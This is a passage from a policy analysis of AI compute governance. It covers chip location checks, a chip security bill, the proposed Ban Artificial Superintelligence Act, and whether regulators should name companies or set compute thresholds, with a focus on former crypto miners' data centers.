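Most location checks would rely on the time a message takes to travel. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light in fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 500 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key or moving the chip.

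*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, supports the bill and notes that developers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia H100s. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, argues that the checks protect privacy and would let Commerce approve more exports with less risk of smuggling. The method is imprecise, which helps with privacy. It could show that a chip was in Texas rather than China, but probably not which of two nearby data centers it was in.

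The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the measure to their annual defense bill.

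The bill would do little about most former miners because their chips never leave the United States. In American export law, the bill's phrase "in-country transfer" means a change of user or use within a foreign country, so the bill would not apply if a lender resold a cluster in Texas. It also would not cover the chips already installed at Helios or Childress, unless their owners later tried to export them.

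Location checks would be more relevant to new GPUs for IREN's sites in British Columbia or HIVE's Canadian cloud. Even there, they would confirm that the chips were in Canada without identifying the customer, who could be anywhere.

Tracking chips within the United States would take a much broader system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs and verify the limits by tracking AI chips and checking their use. The same rules would apply to a former miner's chips as to anyone else's. This would close most of the gaps described here, but it would require an agreement between two governments that don't trust each other.

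### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover

A bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. It would also pause work on less capable but still advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Companies would later need a charter to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

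The threshold matches the EU's and applies to the model, so the developer's size and the site's history would not matter. A start-up could reach it by renting less than a tenth of Horizon 1 for 90 days.

The bill's effect on landlords and cloud operators is less certain. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. But Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that another provision bars anyone from possessing or funding a system with any of six warning signs, including the ability to automate AI research.

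The developer would clearly fall under that provision, and so might its investors. A cloud operator might "possess" a model stored on its servers, especially if it owned the chips, as IREN does. Riot would have a much stronger defence, since it only supplies land and electricity for Anthropic's equipment. Cloud operators would still have a strong reason to ask what their customers were training, because the penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

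The bill would therefore cover more developers than a short list of companies would, but officials would still have to find those who didn't come forward. Cluster reports or landlords' notices would help. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, would rather ban it directly than limit data centers. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation* argues that a domestic construction ban blocks only one route to superintelligence and leaves foreign developers free to continue. That is a good objection to relying on a construction ban, but not to requiring existing sites to report.

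### Naming companies or setting thresholds

Neither side of this debate seems to have published work on former miners, so applying its arguments to them takes some inference.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating the largest AI developers as companies rather than regulating individual models. The rules would apply to a company based on a trigger such as its research spending. This would spare small companies the cost of compliance and let regulators examine everything a large developer does. It would also protect privacy, since fewer cloud operators would have to hand over customer information.

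Cost is a weaker objection to a short cluster report than to a full safety regime. The 5,000 hours of work a year that Commerce estimates would cost very little compared with a cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents. Privacy is a more serious concern, because a customer list can reveal a developer's plans. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest limiting checks to very large users and to information that operators already have.

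Supporters of a short list can also point out that it already covers most of the computing power. Former miners own less than 1% of the computing power at large AI sites, and many of their tenants are leading developers or hyperscalers. Pilz and Heim's argument that splitting a training run adds data centers without adding many owners also supports this view. The best reply is that a regulator could overlook only a small share of computing power and still miss a large training run. Core42's part of Lake Mariner has about 0.5% of the capacity at large sites, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in under seven weeks.

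Egan, Heim and their colleagues argue for capacity thresholds for cloud customers, and Biden's Commerce Department applied such thresholds to clusters. The case for them is stronger when ownership changes quickly. A list based on past revenue would have been slow to include CoreWeave or Fluidstack. A threshold would apply to a lender that took over a cluster, or to a buyer, without anyone updating a list. Commerce's requirement to report plans six months ahead could also reveal a new operator before its chips were running.

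*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed number is a poor guide to danger. This is a stronger objection to using thresholds to identify dangerous models than to using them to decide who should file a report. Cluster thresholds also go out of date. When Commerce made its proposal in September 2024, 10^20 operations per second was about half the capacity of the largest AI site. By November 2026, it was about 3% of Colossus 2's capacity.

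Egan and Heim would let the government adjust the threshold, and the direction of the adjustment would determine whether former mines are covered. If Commerce had kept the threshold at half the largest site, it would now be about 740,000 H100-equivalents, and no converted mine would be covered. To find every cluster that could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 8-bit precision, Commerce would have to lower the threshold to about 19,000 H100-equivalents. That would cover Dalton and Horizon 1, along with many operators that have no plans to train a large model.

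A regulator could use both approaches. It could require audits and safety frameworks only from the largest developers, and just a short confidential report from anyone whose clusters together exceeded the lower threshold. Small operators would have some extra paperwork, but the regulator would have a current list of who held the chips and could ask them about their customers when it had a reason to.
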